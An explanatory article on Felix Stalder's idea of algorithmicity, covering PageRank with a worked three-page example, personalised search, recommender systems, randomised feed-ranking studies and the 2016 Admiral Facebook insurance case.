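# Felix Stalder's concept of algorithmicity and the automated sorting of information

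## What does Stalder mean by algorithmicity, and why does he think it unavoidable?

The media theorist Felix Stalder uses the term algorithmicity (in German *Algorithmizität*) for contemporary culture's dependence on automated sorting. Software cuts a mass of data down to an amount people can take in, and people then think and act on the basis of what is left. Stalder, who is professor of digital culture and the theory of networks at the Zurich University of the Arts, set the idea out in *Kultur der Digitalität* (2016), which Valentine Pakis translated into English as *The Digital Condition* (2018).

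The book has three parts. "Evolution" is a history of how Western culture reached its present state, with some roots in the nineteenth century. "Forms" describes the features that cultural practices now share, ending with algorithmicity. "Politics" discusses the directions in which this culture could still develop.

### The digital condition and its three forms

Stalder uses "culture" broadly, to cover every process in which people negotiate social meaning: what they take to be right, beautiful or worth wanting. By this definition, a dispute over the school curriculum is as much a part of culture as a novel. One of his examples is a 2014 dispute in Baden-Württemberg over how sex education should treat sexual diversity, in which opponents collected almost 200,000 signatures, largely through social media.

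The "digital condition" (*Digitalität*) is the set of relations among people and things that now rest on digital networks. It includes relations that are not themselves digital, since people apply habits they first learned online when they make printed matter or run a meeting. In a 2019 interview, which Hauck-Thum and Noller published in *Was ist Digitalität?* (2021), Stalder compared digitisation to the spread of literacy, and the digital condition to the book culture that literacy made possible. He dates the dominance of the digital condition from around 2000.

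Three forms shape this condition: referentiality, communality and algorithmicity. Referentiality means making new cultural work and meaning by selecting and combining existing material. Communality means stabilising meaning through a frame of reference that a group shares and maintains.

The interview illustrates all three forms with an everyday example. Someone picks one picture from the millions available and shares it, which tells others that it matters (referentiality). Friends "like" it and share pictures of their own, and together they develop a common sense of what is worth looking at (communality). The platform's software has recorded that this person liked the last ten cat pictures, so it shows an eleventh. If the person likes that one too, the like both confirms the software's selection and helps adjust the next one (algorithmicity). The three forms overlap, so in practice it would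 be hard to say which of them produced the taste for cats.

German-language education research has adopted Stalder's vocabulary. In Hauck-Thum and Noller's edited volume, Petra Anders introduces the forms to teachers of German and looks for classroom material that could train the skills they require. Other contributors apply Stalder's idea of a digital culture to primary schools and to school reform in general.

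In the introduction to *Kultur der Digitalität*, Stalder defines algorithmicity by the automated decision procedures that characterize the new cultural landscape. These procedures reduce and shape the surplus of information so that people can draw from machine-produced data something they can perceive and act on, alone or together. He adds that humans and machines generate so much data that we would be blind without algorithms.

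This definition involves two operations, reducing information and shaping it. A list of ten links is shorter than the web, and its format lets a person read it from the top. At the start of "Forms", Stalder defines algorithmicity more loosely, as whatever in cultural processes is "(pre-)arranged by the activities of machines". This definition is broader because a machine could arrange things even when there aren't too many of them. His argument that algorithmicity is unavoidable supports only the narrower definition, which concerns a surplus of information.

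### Why some machine has to sort first

Stalder begins with the growing number of people who take part in making public meaning, and turns to computers only later. He argues that this number has risen since the 1960s because work increasingly consisted of communicating, marginalised groups insisted on speaking for themselves, and globalisation brought into contact cultures that no longer fitted a scheme of centre and periphery. He recalls the television debates of the 1950s and 1960s, in which white men with important institutional posts mostly talked to one another. He also cites the economist Fritz Machlup, who in 1962 counted 43 per cent of American workers in the "knowledge economy", a category broad enough to include secretaries typing up dictation.

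The internet arrived after these changes had started. In an essay for the *Demokratie* issue of Synergie (2018), a magazine on digital teaching, Stalder notes that about 6 per cent of people in Germany had internet access in 1997 and 53 per cent in 2003. He insists that the technology spread where there was a need for it and did not cause the upheaval.

The older institutions could not cope with the volume of material published today. They filtered before publication. A good newspaper divided the world into home politics, foreign affairs, business, sport and culture, and it stayed readable because its editors left out most topics and most possible speakers. From the 1960s on, critics objected to that exclusion. Now everyone can publish, and Stalder says everyone must, and the filtering starts afterwards. Even a good newsroom could not represent the range of subjects and opinions that now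 reaches the public.

People do part of this later filtering. Whoever shares a link singles it out from the stream. In Stalder's attractive explanation, this small act has value because it takes a little of a person's lifetime, the one resource here that nobody can copy or digitise. Groups of friends extend the effect, because each sees what the others have picked. But this scarcity presumably also limits the effect, since a community has only so many hours. Stalder judges that the reach of a community's ordering remains very restricted.

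Some material is too vast for any community to work through. Sensors and other machines produce data around the clock. The web has billions of sites, and no central body decides what may appear there, so readers depend on search engines. Stalder said in the interview that he can begin to engage with what the links contain only after Google has reduced 100 million possible links to ten. By then, much of the selection has already been made without anyone seeing it.

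Stalder therefore concludes in the Synergie essay that there is no way back. He argues that people need intelligent machines to find their way in a complex and fast-changing world, whether to get round a traffic jam with a live map or to organise an energy supply that does not wreck the planet. In his view, pre-sorting makes people reliant on systems they cannot inspect, but it also lets them act on their own account in an environment of this size.

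For Stalder, algorithmicity is necessary if people want to act in a world with this much information, because an automated process has to reduce it before they can judge it for themselves. A critic could object that people might want less information. Stalder would have to reply with his history, in which the growth of information has too many independent sources for anyone to reverse it.

### Does scale settle the matter?

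People managed earlier floods of information with paper, which is an obvious objection to Stalder's claim that algorithmicity is unavoidable. He describes one such flood himself under the heading "Information overload 1.0". Between 1450 and 1500, European printers produced more books than had been produced in the previous thousand years. Scholars and publishers responded with conventions: author, publisher and date on each book, page numbers, catalogues, and citations to single passages. Stalder also describes the modern scientific method as a response to the growing number of publications in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, since it required scholars to tie each new argument to existing ones.

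These devices lasted a long time. In *Patterns*, the Munich sociologist Nassehi (2024) remembers searching for literature around 1980 in the card catalogue at Münster, and taking the train about 100 kilometres to Bielefeld because the library there had microfiche. This slow method worked because a librarian could handle each title once and the stock grew slowly enough for the staff to keep up. Nobody could catalogue billions of changing web pages that way.

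Stalder uses the United States census as an example of manual methods becoming inadequate. The constitution requires a count every ten years, and by the late 1880s officials could no longer finish evaluating one before the next was due. At a conference in 1889 they considered three proposals. Two refined the existing manual methods, while the third, from the engineer Hermann Hollerith, used punched cards and a machine to process them. Hollerith's firm later became IBM. Stalder concludes that from the early 1890s the most advanced processes in society were too complex to understand or steer without data-processing technology.

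The census is good evidence that we need machines to tally information on a large scale, but weaker evidence for algorithmicity. Hollerith's machines counted answers to questions that officials had already chosen, and did not select which households were worth reading about. The argument that we also need machines to choose what we see first depends on the web, which has no agreed set of questions.

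Scale is therefore a good answer to the objection for search, but a weaker one elsewhere. Someone who follows a hundred friends could read their posts in the order they arrive. Wikipedia, which Stalder admires, is enormous, yet people edit it and argue over it in public, with every version and dispute open to view. This suggests that communal filtering has more than a "very restricted" reach. His claim that we rely on machine help in *all* areas looks too strong.

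Stalder also says that people who respond to the overwhelming sphere of information contribute to its further expansion. Sorting therefore creates some of the need for more sorting, because it makes a larger volume of information bearable, and people and companies then add even more.

Even where automated sorting is plainly necessary, it can be done in more than one way. *Algorithmic culture* (Striphas, 2015) recounts how, over the Easter weekend of 2009, people noticed that gay and lesbian books had vanished from Amazon's sales rankings, searches and bestseller lists. A technician in France had reportedly changed one database attribute, "adult", from false to true, and the change had spread through the company's catalogues worldwide. It affected more than 57,000 books, including titles on health and reproductive medicine. Amazon called it a cataloguing error, but a customer service agent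 had already told one affected writer that the company had a policy of keeping "adult" material out of most listings. A shop with that many books needs software to order them, but somebody at Amazon had chosen to hide books flagged "adult" and had chosen which headings the flag covered, and neither choice was necessary.

Stalder would readily agree. He holds that such systems, and the data that go into them, are full of explicit and implicit assumptions. The claim that "we would be blind without algorithms" supports using algorithms in general, but it doesn't justify any particular one.

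### What is inevitable and what stays open

Stalder writes that the cultural forms he describes arise from irreversible historical changes "with a certain inevitability", but he treats the political dynamics in the last part of the book as open to people's influence. That part contrasts two tendencies: post-democracy, in which everyone can speak but a few decide, and the commons, in which those who take part in a shared resource also decide about it. In his preface to the English edition, from July 2017, Stalder accepts that the structural transformation was beyond anyone's deliberate influence but insists that "there is no inevitability about what we want to do". He considers talk of a lack of alternatives to be ideology that serves a political agenda.

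It therefore matters where the form ends and the politics begins. The need to reduce the flood of information belongs to the form. The politics should include whether the sorting uses data about individual users, whether a company or a public body runs it, and whether outsiders can inspect its rules. Most people have only encountered automated sorting as Google or Facebook does it, so it is easy to mistake those companies' choices for features of the form itself.

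Stalder also limits his argument to the cultural development of the transatlantic West. His account of widening participation rests on Western episodes, such as the West German gay movement and the decline of a certain kind of television panel, and a country with a different history might have reached mass communication without them. But his point about billions of web pages holds wherever people use the web.

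Critics have mostly questioned Stalder's evidence and his treatment of politics. Herman (2020), in *Felix Stalder, The Digital Condition*, a review of the book, found the description of the digital original but the support for it piecemeal, with far-flung examples. Berg, Rakowski and Thiel, in *The Digital Constellation* (2020), group Stalder with Nassehi and other German-language theorists of the digital society and fault how these accounts conceive of politics and democracy. A third reviewer, Vincent August, traced some of Stalder's conceptual tools to cybernetics, the study of control through feedback, and Stalder has said he fully agrees that this framework is limiting. His argument that algorithmicity is necessary resembles cybernetic thinking, since it holds that as complexity rises, society must find a new means of control or lose control. Such an argument is good at showing that something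 has to fill a function, but much less useful for explaining who gains from what fills it.

### Two neighbouring accounts

Ted Striphas's essay is more concerned than Stalder with who gains. Striphas uses "algorithmic culture", a term he takes from Alexander Galloway, to mean that people have delegated the work of culture to computers, which now sort, classify and rank people, places, objects and ideas. Stalder starts from an excess of information, whereas Striphas starts from work that people used to do, often badly and with contempt for those they excluded, and asks what happens when firms take it over behind trade secrets and non-disclosure agreements. The Victorian critic Matthew Arnold wanted culture to be "a principle of authority" against anarchy, and Striphas thinks algorithms increasingly fill that role. The companies speak of the wisdom of crowds, while the process by which a society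 argues out its values becomes private. The two accounts are compatible, but "delegating" makes the change sound less inevitable than Stalder's word "blind" does, because people could delegate differently.

Armin Nassehi, by contrast, asks what problem digitalisation solves, and answers that it is the complexity and, above all, the regularity of society. He argues that modern people behave in far more patterned ways than they suppose, and that the patterns can be seen only by digital means. Modern society was therefore digital in structure before it had computers, and the technology succeeded because it suited that structure. Nassehi calls *The Digital Condition* very readable but counts it among the works that presuppose digitalisation without explaining it, which seems a little unfair. The textbook *Digitalisierung* (2023) presents both men as denying that computers caused the change, and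 Stalder's claim that new technologies could spread only where a need existed is fairly close to Nassehi's own.

Stalder and Nassehi do differ over what the machines face. Stalder sees a chaotic surplus that has to be reduced and shaped, while Nassehi sees an order that nobody could see at first glance. If Nassehi is right, a good sorting system finds regularities that already exist, and we can sensibly ask whether it has found them correctly. Stalder doubts that a system can simply find them. In the Synergie essay, he writes that algorithms help write the world rather than represent it, because they help determine what people see and which courses of action are open to them.

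## How do algorithms sort information in Stalder's account?

Whether a sorting system finds an order or creates one depends on how it works and how much of the surrounding organisation we count as part of it. In computing, an algorithm is a finite list of unambiguous steps that turns an input into an output, such as long division or a step-by-step method for sorting exam papers by mark. Stalder (2017), in *Algorithmen, die wir brauchen* ("The algorithms we need"), uses the word more broadly to mean computer code together with the social systems and institutional processes in which longer or shorter parts of a chain of decisions are automated.

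Stalder's wider definition of an algorithm suits ranking because putting numbers in order is the easy part. Someone first has to decide what to measure about each web page or post to give it a number. Stalder counts that decision as part of the algorithm, while the textbook definition places it before the algorithm begins.

The measuring is hard because computers work with signs and not with their meanings. Stalder calls information digitally coded when people store it in a limited set of discrete signs that are meaningless in themselves, as in a mosaic or an alphabet. Such signs are easy to copy and rearrange without loss. But a program can't directly judge whether a page is worth reading, so it has to use a proxy, a number that is easy to measure and stands in for worth. Herman complains that the book digresses into Alan Turing and the first calculating machines. That seems a bit harsh,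 since Turing's work defined precisely what a machine can do by following rules without understanding them, and a search engine works under the same restriction.

### Directories and search engines

In Sudmann and Stalder's *Interview Felix Stalder*, Stalder says that Google Search and social media recommendation systems were the main examples of algorithmic pre-sorting when he wrote the book. Search is the simpler of the two because users type in what they want.

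Before search engines took over, people tried to organise the web as librarians organise books. At Yahoo and the Open Directory Project, editors looked at websites and filed each one in a hierarchy of headings. This arrangement existed before anyone searched it, and it was the same for everybody.

A directory works only if people agree on its headings. Melvil Dewey's nineteenth-century library classification put all religions other than Christianity under a single number, 290. Librarians accepted this for a long time, but a worldwide public has no common scheme to start from. Stalder mentions that in 2014 Facebook raised the number of gender options for its more than one billion users from two to sixty. He offers this as a sign that cultural possibilities are multiplying, but it also shows the difficulty of maintaining a fixed list, since each new option covers people the old list had left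 out.

A search engine avoids the problem by not filing pages under categories. A program called a crawler follows links and copies the pages it reaches. Other software builds an index that lists the pages containing each word. When someone types a query, the engine finds the matching pages, scores each one and lists the highest-scoring pages first. A page about Sikh weddings can come first for one query and four-thousandth for another, so it doesn't need a permanent place under religion, India or catering.

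Stalder describes the result as a translation of "big data" into "small data". Big data normally means large datasets that companies analyse, but Stalder contrasts it with the amount of information a person can take in.

One advantage of the directory was that its bias was visible. Anyone who objected to number 290 could point to it on the shelf. A search engine has no such heading, so critics have to infer its assumptions from the lists it produces or from whatever its makers publish about the scoring.

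### PageRank, or counting links as votes

Google's founders did publish their original scoring method. Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page described PageRank in 1998, when they were graduate students at Stanford. They treated a link from one page to another as a vote for the page it leads to, much as scholars treat citations as a sign that a paper matters. Votes from important pages count for more, and a page is important if important pages link to it. This sounds circular, and it is, but the arithmetic still has a definite answer:

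PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d · Σ PR(q)/L(q)

PR(p) is the score of page p, and N is the number of pages in the collection. The sum Σ runs over every page q that links to p. PR(q) is the score of q, and L(q) is the number of links on it, so q's score is divided equally among the pages it links to. The damping factor d is a number between 0 and 1, usually 0.85.

One can picture a reader who, on each page, follows a random link with probability d or jumps to a random page in the collection with probability 1 − d. If every page has at least one link, a page's score is the long-run share of time this reader spends on it, and the scores add up to 1.

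Take a web of three pages. A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. With d = 0.85, every page receives (1 − 0.85)/3 = 0.05 regardless of its links. The rest comes from votes:

- A = 0.05 + 0.85 × C
- B = 0.05 + 0.85 × A/2
- C = 0.05 + 0.85 × (A/2 + B)

A computer can start by giving each page a score of one third, then apply the three lines repeatedly, using the previous round's scores each time.

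| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| After one round | 0.333 | 0.192 | 0.475 |
| After two rounds | 0.454 | 0.192 | 0.355 |
| After three rounds | 0.351 | 0.243 | 0.406 |
| Settled | 0.388 | 0.215 | 0.397 |

If we only counted links, C would have two votes and A and B one each. PageRank scores A almost as high as C, because A's single vote comes from C, which has the highest score in the collection and links to no other page. B's single vote counts for less because it comes from A, which splits its vote between two pages.

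Now suppose someone adds a link from C to B. C's vote is then split as well, so A falls from 0.388 to about 0.234 and B rises to 0.333. A falls even though nobody has removed a link to it or changed its text, because a page's rank depends on what people do on other pages, often ones its author has never seen.

Bernhard Rieder, a media scholar who wrote a history of the method in 2012, calls PageRank a "recursive status index". "Status" seems the right word because the formula doesn't measure whether a page is accurate or well written. The scores don't depend on the query either, so Google could compute them in advance and later combine them with measures of how well each page matched the search terms.

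Stalder and Nassehi disagree over whether sorting finds an order, and PageRank supports both sides. Millions of people had already made the links for their own reasons, and the calculation reveals a pattern in them that nobody could have seen by reading, which is the kind of discovery Nassehi describes. But Brin and Page chose to treat a link as approval, although people also link to things they despise, and to let well-connected pages pass on more approval than obscure ones. Those choices favour sites that are already prominent. Once a high rank was worth money, people also began to place links to raise a site's rank, so PageRank was partly measuring an order it had caused.

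### Personalisation

A ranking built only on links uses no information about the person searching. Someone who types "mercury" might want the planet, the metal or the singer, and links only indicate which of these is most popular. To guess better, the search engine needs a record of its users as well as of web pages.

Such a record builds up with little effort. A search company's servers can log each query with the time, the browser's language and a network address that gives a rough location. A cookie, a small file the site leaves on the user's computer, links one visit to the next. If the log shows a week of searches about telescopes, the software can estimate that this user is more likely to click on a page about the planet, and it ranks such pages higher. When the user clicks on one, the servers add that click to the log.

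These records reveal a great deal about people. In August 2006, AOL released the search histories of more than 650,000 users without their names, but the searches were so personal that outsiders could still track some of the users down. Stalder recalls in the interview that an early project on surveillance made him alert to questions that people later discussed as surveillance capitalism. Personalisation is a good reason to consider surveillance and sorting together, because the log used to tailor a user's results also holds personal information about that user.

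The file is detailed in some places and empty in others, though, because it holds only what people did on machines that kept records. Somebody still has to interpret it. A person who reads about dementia for an hour, for example, may be worried about a parent. In December 2007 Google Reader, a service for following websites, began showing users' shared items to all their Gmail chat contacts. Google's engineers had apparently assumed that contacts were friends, but users pointed out that their contacts included colleagues and business acquaintances they didn't want to hear from or share with.

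### Recommender systems, where nobody asks a question

On a social media feed or a video site, the user often types nothing, so a recommender system has to predict from behaviour alone what the user will respond to. The same loop then determines the whole selection.

Suppose Mira has watched four videos about baking bread to the end and left two about cars after a few seconds. The platform records this. Its software finds that many other people who finished the same bread videos also finished one about building a clay oven, so it estimates a high probability that Mira would finish it too. It makes the same kind of estimate for thousands of other videos and puts the videos with the highest estimates at the top of her screen. Mira watches the oven video, perhaps because she likes ovens and perhaps because it was the first thing she saw. The platform records that she watched it and uses that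 record in its next estimate.

Those two reasons are hard to separate using the record. People click on items near the top partly because of their position, so a system that treats each click as evidence of taste alone will overestimate how well its earlier choices matched people's tastes. Engineers try to correct for this, for example by showing some items in random positions. But in ordinary use, nobody has a record of what Mira would have watched if the list had been different.

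Platforms also have to decide how much each kind of response counts. Imagine two posts. The software estimates a 20 per cent chance that Mira will like the first and a 1 per cent chance that she will reply to it. For the second, the estimates are 5 per cent for a like and 4 per cent for a reply. If a like is worth one point and a reply two, the first post scores 0.22 and the second 0.13. If a reply is worth ten points, the second post wins by 0.45 to 0.30. The predictions are the same, but the order changes because somebody at the company decided that replies matter more. Posts that start arguments tend to get replies, so this decision tends to move them up the ranking.

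In *The Digital Condition and the Reconstitution of the Public(s)*, an essay for museums and other cultural institutions, Stalder (2021) describes these systems as mostly geared towards material that generates further engagement. He suggests that a museum which lets visitors share and rework what they see will also influence how the algorithms treat the museum. The three forms overlap here much as they did with the cat pictures.

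In the same essay, Stalder says that an institution can do little beyond this, because outside its own archives a museum has access to neither the data nor the algorithms that organise them. He therefore advises museums to keep up with changes to Google's and Facebook's filtering, which he says are sometimes rather drastic. This is sensible advice, but museums must still guess at rules that these companies can change suddenly.

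### When two people see different lists

Critics sometimes overlook a benefit of personalisation. A single ranking for everyone pushes people towards what is already popular, while one that takes account of a person's habits can show a small site on an obscure subject to the few people who care about it.

When an algorithm gives people different lists, they lose a common object to argue about. Newspaper readers all get the same front page, so they can argue about what the editors left off it. Someone with a personalised list can't tell from it whether a source is missing because of their own past behaviour, because the company changed its rules, or because the company chose to hide that source. Comparing it with another person's list is of limited help, since the two would differ anyway.

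In 2009, gay and lesbian books vanished from Amazon's sales rankings. Writers noticed within days and compared notes, which they could do because every customer saw the same sales rank for a book. If each customer had seen a private ranking, a writer whose book had disappeared might have blamed their own browsing history. Researchers can still detect such removals in personalized rankings by setting up many test accounts or asking volunteers to donate their data, but this takes more money and planning than looking at a web page, which was all the writers had to do in 2009.

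This is a bigger problem for Stalder's idea of communality than it may first appear. Groups still form around things their members pass to one another. But if the software has already given each member a different selection to pass on, the group can no longer inspect or correct part of its shared frame of reference.

### When the rule itself comes from data

Two people wrote PageRank's ranking rule, but in many newer systems a computer derives the rule from examples. This is machine learning, and for a feed it works roughly as follows. Engineers collect a very large number of records of posts shown to users, each with facts about the post and the user and whether the user clicked. A program starts with arbitrary weights for those facts and uses them to predict whether the user clicked in each case. It compares its predictions with what happened, adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and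 repeats this until the predictions stop improving. The platform then uses the weights to rank new posts.

Stalder describes big data as a flood that algorithms reduce to something manageable. When a ranking is learned, the rule for reducing the data also comes from the data itself, so more data can improve the sorting. This gives companies a reason to want more data, apart from any need of their users.

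Explaining why one item ranks above another also becomes much harder. In the three-page example, anyone can redo the sums and see that A fell because C split its vote. A learned ranking may combine thousands of facts through millions of weights. Engineers can change an input and see how the output changes, but they may not be able to state the reason briefly. People still choose what the program should predict and which past cases it learns from, which is one reason to be careful with the phrase "self-learning".

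Herman reports that Stalder also discusses "data behaviorism", the Belgian legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy's term for predicting what people will do from their recorded behaviour without asking about their reasons. The recommender that offered Mira a clay oven is a good example. Its predictions could be excellent even if nobody at the company knew why bread bakers like such ovens.

According to Herman, Stalder also holds that algorithms reify existing structures, meaning that they make the way things happen to be look fixed. Learned ranking is one fairly simple way this can happen. If a platform has always shown local musicians far down the list, few people will have clicked on them, and a program trained on those clicks will predict that few people want them. Some of this was already visible when Stalder was writing, but he followed developments only to early 2016 and decided against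 updating the book for the translation. His account therefore relies on systems whose rules people could still more or less describe.

### Does the order change what people think and do?

Stalder claims that pre-sorting influences how people understand the world and act in it. Researchers can test at least part of this claim by changing the order of a feed for some randomly chosen users and leaving it unchanged for others.

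The largest such test, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues, 2023), found no detectable change in users' political knowledge or polarisation. During the 2020 United States election, the researchers worked with Meta to replace the usual ranking with a newest-first feed for three months. The study covered more than 23,000 people on Facebook and more than 21,000 on Instagram, all of whom had agreed to take part. Those with the newest-first feed spent much less time on the platforms, and they saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources.

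This result counts against a strong version of Stalder's claim, in which whoever controls the order of information also determines people's opinions. It is weaker evidence against his actual claim, because the new order changed what people saw and how long they stayed, which is already an influence on perception and action. Newest-first is also an automated order, so the study compared two ways of sorting and did not test the effect of having none.

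A more targeted change did move attitudes. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues (2025) wrote a browser extension that reordered people's X feeds as they loaded, without needing the platform's permission. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or anti-democratic attitudes. During the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 participants used the extension for ten days. Some saw fewer of these posts, some saw more, and control groups kept their usual order. Seeing fewer made people feel warmer towards the opposing party by a little over two points on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them feel colder by a similar amount. The effect is small, but it came from moving one kind of post for ten days, and people use these feeds for years.

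The most interesting result for Stalder's account comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, in which Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active American users of X to the platform's ranked feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one used X more, and some of their views shifted to the right. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans stress, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Their party identification and their feelings about the other side did not change. People who moved from the ranked feed to the chronological one showed no comparable shift.

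The researchers traced this asymmetry to the accounts users had chosen to follow. The ranked feed showed people more posts from conservative activists, and some users began following those activists and continued after the ranking was gone. Because a chronological feed is made up of the accounts a person follows, the earlier ranking still affected what these users saw. The same effect may partly explain the null result at Meta, where most participants had presumably spent years choosing friends and pages while using a ranked feed before it was switched off.

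## Who decides what the algorithms are for?

Software can rank people as well as posts, and its rankings may determine who pays more for insurance or who loses a job. Stalder discusses such decisions in his 2017 essay *Algorithmen, die wir brauchen*, which starts from three assumptions. First, we need algorithms, because nobody could run a power grid with thousands of small, fluctuating sources without them. Second, many of the algorithms we have are poorly made, especially those that sort people. Third, poor quality is only part of the problem, because even a well-made algorithm serves the purposes of whoever commissioned it.

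Stalder wrote the essay for the Rosa Luxemburg Foundation, which is close to Germany's Left party, and the first assumption seems meant for readers there who would rather do without algorithms. He argues that a politics of emancipation that rejected algorithms would retreat into "reactionary simplification".

### What Admiral wanted from Facebook

Car insurers have no record of how a new driver drives. In November 2016 Admiral, one of Britain's biggest car insurers, announced Firstcarquote, an app that would assess applicants by their Facebook posts and likes instead. According to Stalder, someone who arranged to meet friends at an exact time would score well, while someone who just wrote "tonight" would not. Frequent use of "always", "never" or exclamation marks counted as a sign of overconfidence, especially in people who rarely wrote "perhaps". Chapman (2016) reported in *Facebook blocks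 Admiral from reading posts* that writing lists was also a good sign.

Admiral's case for this had some logic. Finextra's *Admiral forced to pull plans to use Facebook posts* quotes the company's argument that some personalities have more accidents and that the usual insurance questions don't measure personality. The system also compared its personality assessments with real claims data, according to Autocar's *Admiral shelves Facebook-snooping insurance product*. A driver who looked careful would get 5 to 15 per cent off, a saving Stalder puts at up to £350 a year.

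Within a day Facebook refused permission, because its rules forbade companies to use its data to decide eligibility. Stalder slightly overstates the result when he says that Admiral then had to withdraw the programme. In a statement printed in Honest John's *Admiral barred from using Facebook to price car insurance* (2016), the insurer said it was launching a reduced version, in which new drivers could log in with Facebook and share some details for a quicker, discounted quote. There had been a public outcry, but Facebook made the decision, and it makes its own money from the same posts.

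Borrell (2016) noted in *Facebook blocks plan to discount car insurance based on social media posts* that Admiral had claimed the app would only lower prices. Stalder objects that "voluntary" means little to young drivers who can't afford to keep their data to themselves. He also thinks the announcement was unusual only in its openness, since companies mostly use such data in the background. Two years later, Which?'s *Could your Facebook posts affect your car insurance quotes?* (2018) was still explaining to British drivers how insurers use public posts.

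Stalder remarks that the model in this case can misjudge many people and still succeed from the insurer's point of view. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 new drivers apply, 100 of them will crash within the year, and each crash costs £8,000. If everyone pays the same, the insurer needs £800 per driver to cover its claims. Now suppose a model picks out 500 drivers as careful, but 45 of them crash, against 55 of the other 500. Judged by who actually crashes, the model is wrong about 490 of the 1,000 people, hardly better than tossing a coin. But the "careful" group costs only £720 per driver, so the insurer can offer those drivers 10 per cent off, win them from its competitors and leave the competitors with the more expensive half. The 445 drivers in the other group who never crash get no discount, and the insurer has no reason to find out who they are.

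Insurers have always worked with averages, though. A cautious nineteen-year-old already pays for the crashes of other nineteen-year-olds, so inaccuracy alone doesn't explain what was wrong with Admiral's plan. Part of the difference is that drivers know their age affects the price, but few would guess that their use of exclamation marks does too. Those who did guess would have to watch how they write to their friends.

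### Faults of craft

Stalder takes a list of four common faults from Cathy O'Neil, the mathematician who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016). One is too much trust in numbers. Numbers look objective because nobody can dispute that one is less than two. But somebody chose what to count and how, and in Stalder's view every further calculation adds another interpretation. People forget this and mistake the model for the world. For example, if Facebook's software classifies a post as cheerful, the company takes that as sufficient evidence that its author is in a good mood. People also apply models they trust to areas the models weren't designed for, which Stalder believes happened with the risk models that failed in the 2008 financial crisis.

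False proxies make this worse. A pupil's progress is too complex to express as a number, so schools use test results instead. People can at least debate whether a good result in PISA, the OECD's international school test, amounts to good learning. Stalder finds it far more serious when officials break such results down to single schools or classes. The arithmetic supports him, because chance affects the average of a small group more. Individual PISA scores have a standard deviation of about 100 points. In a random sample of 5,000 pupils, chance typically moves the average by about 100/√5000, or 1.4 points. In a class of 25, it is 100/√25, or 20 points, whatever the teacher contributed. Yet employers use figures like these to judge teachers, who can lose their jobs over them. Stalder adds that a model which checks how close people come to a preset value prescribes how they should be rather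 than describing them.

People also adapt their behaviour to whatever is measured. Website owners change their pages to climb the search rankings, and researchers form citation cartels to raise their publication scores. If Admiral's app had survived, learner drivers would soon have been advising one another to give exact meeting times in their posts and to write "perhaps". Institutions often keep their methods secret so that people go on behaving as if nobody were scoring them. This protects the measure but leads to the last fault on the list, a lack of transparency and correction, because people who don't know how a system judged them can't show that it was wrong.

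The essay doesn't really resolve the dilemma that people can game a rule if it is public and can't challenge it if it is secret. One way around this is to measure something that is hard to fake, as insurers do when they record speed and braking with a box in the car or an app on the phone. Those records are a much better proxy for how someone drives than punctuation is, but collecting them also involves much closer surveillance. Anyone who objected to Admiral's method only because it was poorly designed would have to welcome this kind of tracking.

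### Someone has to choose A and B

Stalder thinks better tools are not enough. He argues that no technology is autonomous, even if people call it intelligent or self-learning. To engineers, "self-learning" means only that a system finds the best way from A to B by trial and error, after somebody has fixed A, B and the measure of what counts as best. For Admiral, A was a new driver's Facebook account, B was a forecast of claims, and success meant a better estimate of risk. The software might have found that almost any word predicted crashes, but it could not have changed its goal to making young drivers safer.

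In politics, talk of intelligent systems suggests an independence that these systems don't have. Stalder attributes such talk partly to enthusiasm and partly to strategy, because it shields the choice of A and B from criticism.

Stalder's example is Siri, Apple's voice assistant. When someone asked how to "jailbreak" an iPhone (remove the restrictions Apple had built into it), Siri answered that it couldn't recommend that. In *Algorithms we need*, his English talk based on the essay, Stalder says one can take this as "friendly advice or as a veiled threat". However clever Siri becomes, it will be Apple's assistant first, because Apple set the limits on what it can do.

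Siri is a slightly odd example, since somebody at Apple had almost certainly written that answer in advance. It shows that a company can tell its product what to do, which was never in dispute, but it shows little about systems that learn. Feeds are a better test. X's ranked feed led some users to follow more conservative activists, quite possibly without anyone at the company choosing this as point B. The company remains responsible, because it chose what the feed should maximise and can change that once it sees the results. But fixing A and B determines less of the outcome than Stalder's account suggests.

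### Is the purpose neoliberal?

Stalder argues that the purpose of these systems almost always fits a neoliberal view of the world. He means that they trace everything back to individuals, who differ from one another and act alone, and that they use rankings to make them compete. They also replace the group, whose members are aware of one another and can act together, with an aggregate, whose members usually don't know they belong to it.

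Admiral's plan fits this description well. Insurance works because people pool money against a common risk. Personalised prices divide the pool into smaller and smaller classes whose members never meet, and each driver does best by looking safer than the others.

According to Stalder, people may think an aggregate emerges spontaneously, as the economist Friedrich Hayek thought market order did, or a few people may build it in a data centre. Mavelli and Cerella argue in *Neoliberalism Against Society?* that digital societies are neoliberal but not spontaneous, because algorithmic code shapes them. That seems right, but it makes "neoliberal" a less comfortable label, because a company that arranges what billions of people see is a kind of central planner, and Hayek spent much of his life arguing against central planning.

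Stalder's other example is Google's "popular times", which shows how busy a shop or a public swimming pool is. Google could have used this information to make people aware of what they do together. In his reading, it instead helps them avoid one another, as if unplanned company were an obstacle to personal efficiency. This reading is a bit of a stretch, since people can also use the chart to find a lively bar, and during the Covid pandemic avoiding crowds was itself a collective aim.

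Stalder's "almost always" is a broad claim. Sprenger (2020), in *Algorithmen. Zur Dominanz einer Analysekategorie*, points out that a Google search for "Algorithms are" brings up an almost endless series of statements about all algorithms, and Stalder's claim is nearly one of them. Public-interest systems are the obvious place to test it.

Public broadcasters don't work for shareholders, yet their recommender systems also choose programmes for each person. In a chapter of *Algorithmic Regimes*, edited by Jarke, Prietl and colleagues, Nikolaus Poechhacker, Marcus Burkhardt and Jan-Hendrik Passoth describe how recommender systems individualise relevance. If they are right, individualisation can come with the technique, whatever the politics of the people who use it. Poechhacker and his colleagues also warn against nostalgia for a single public, since broadcasters always had to construct the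 audience they addressed.

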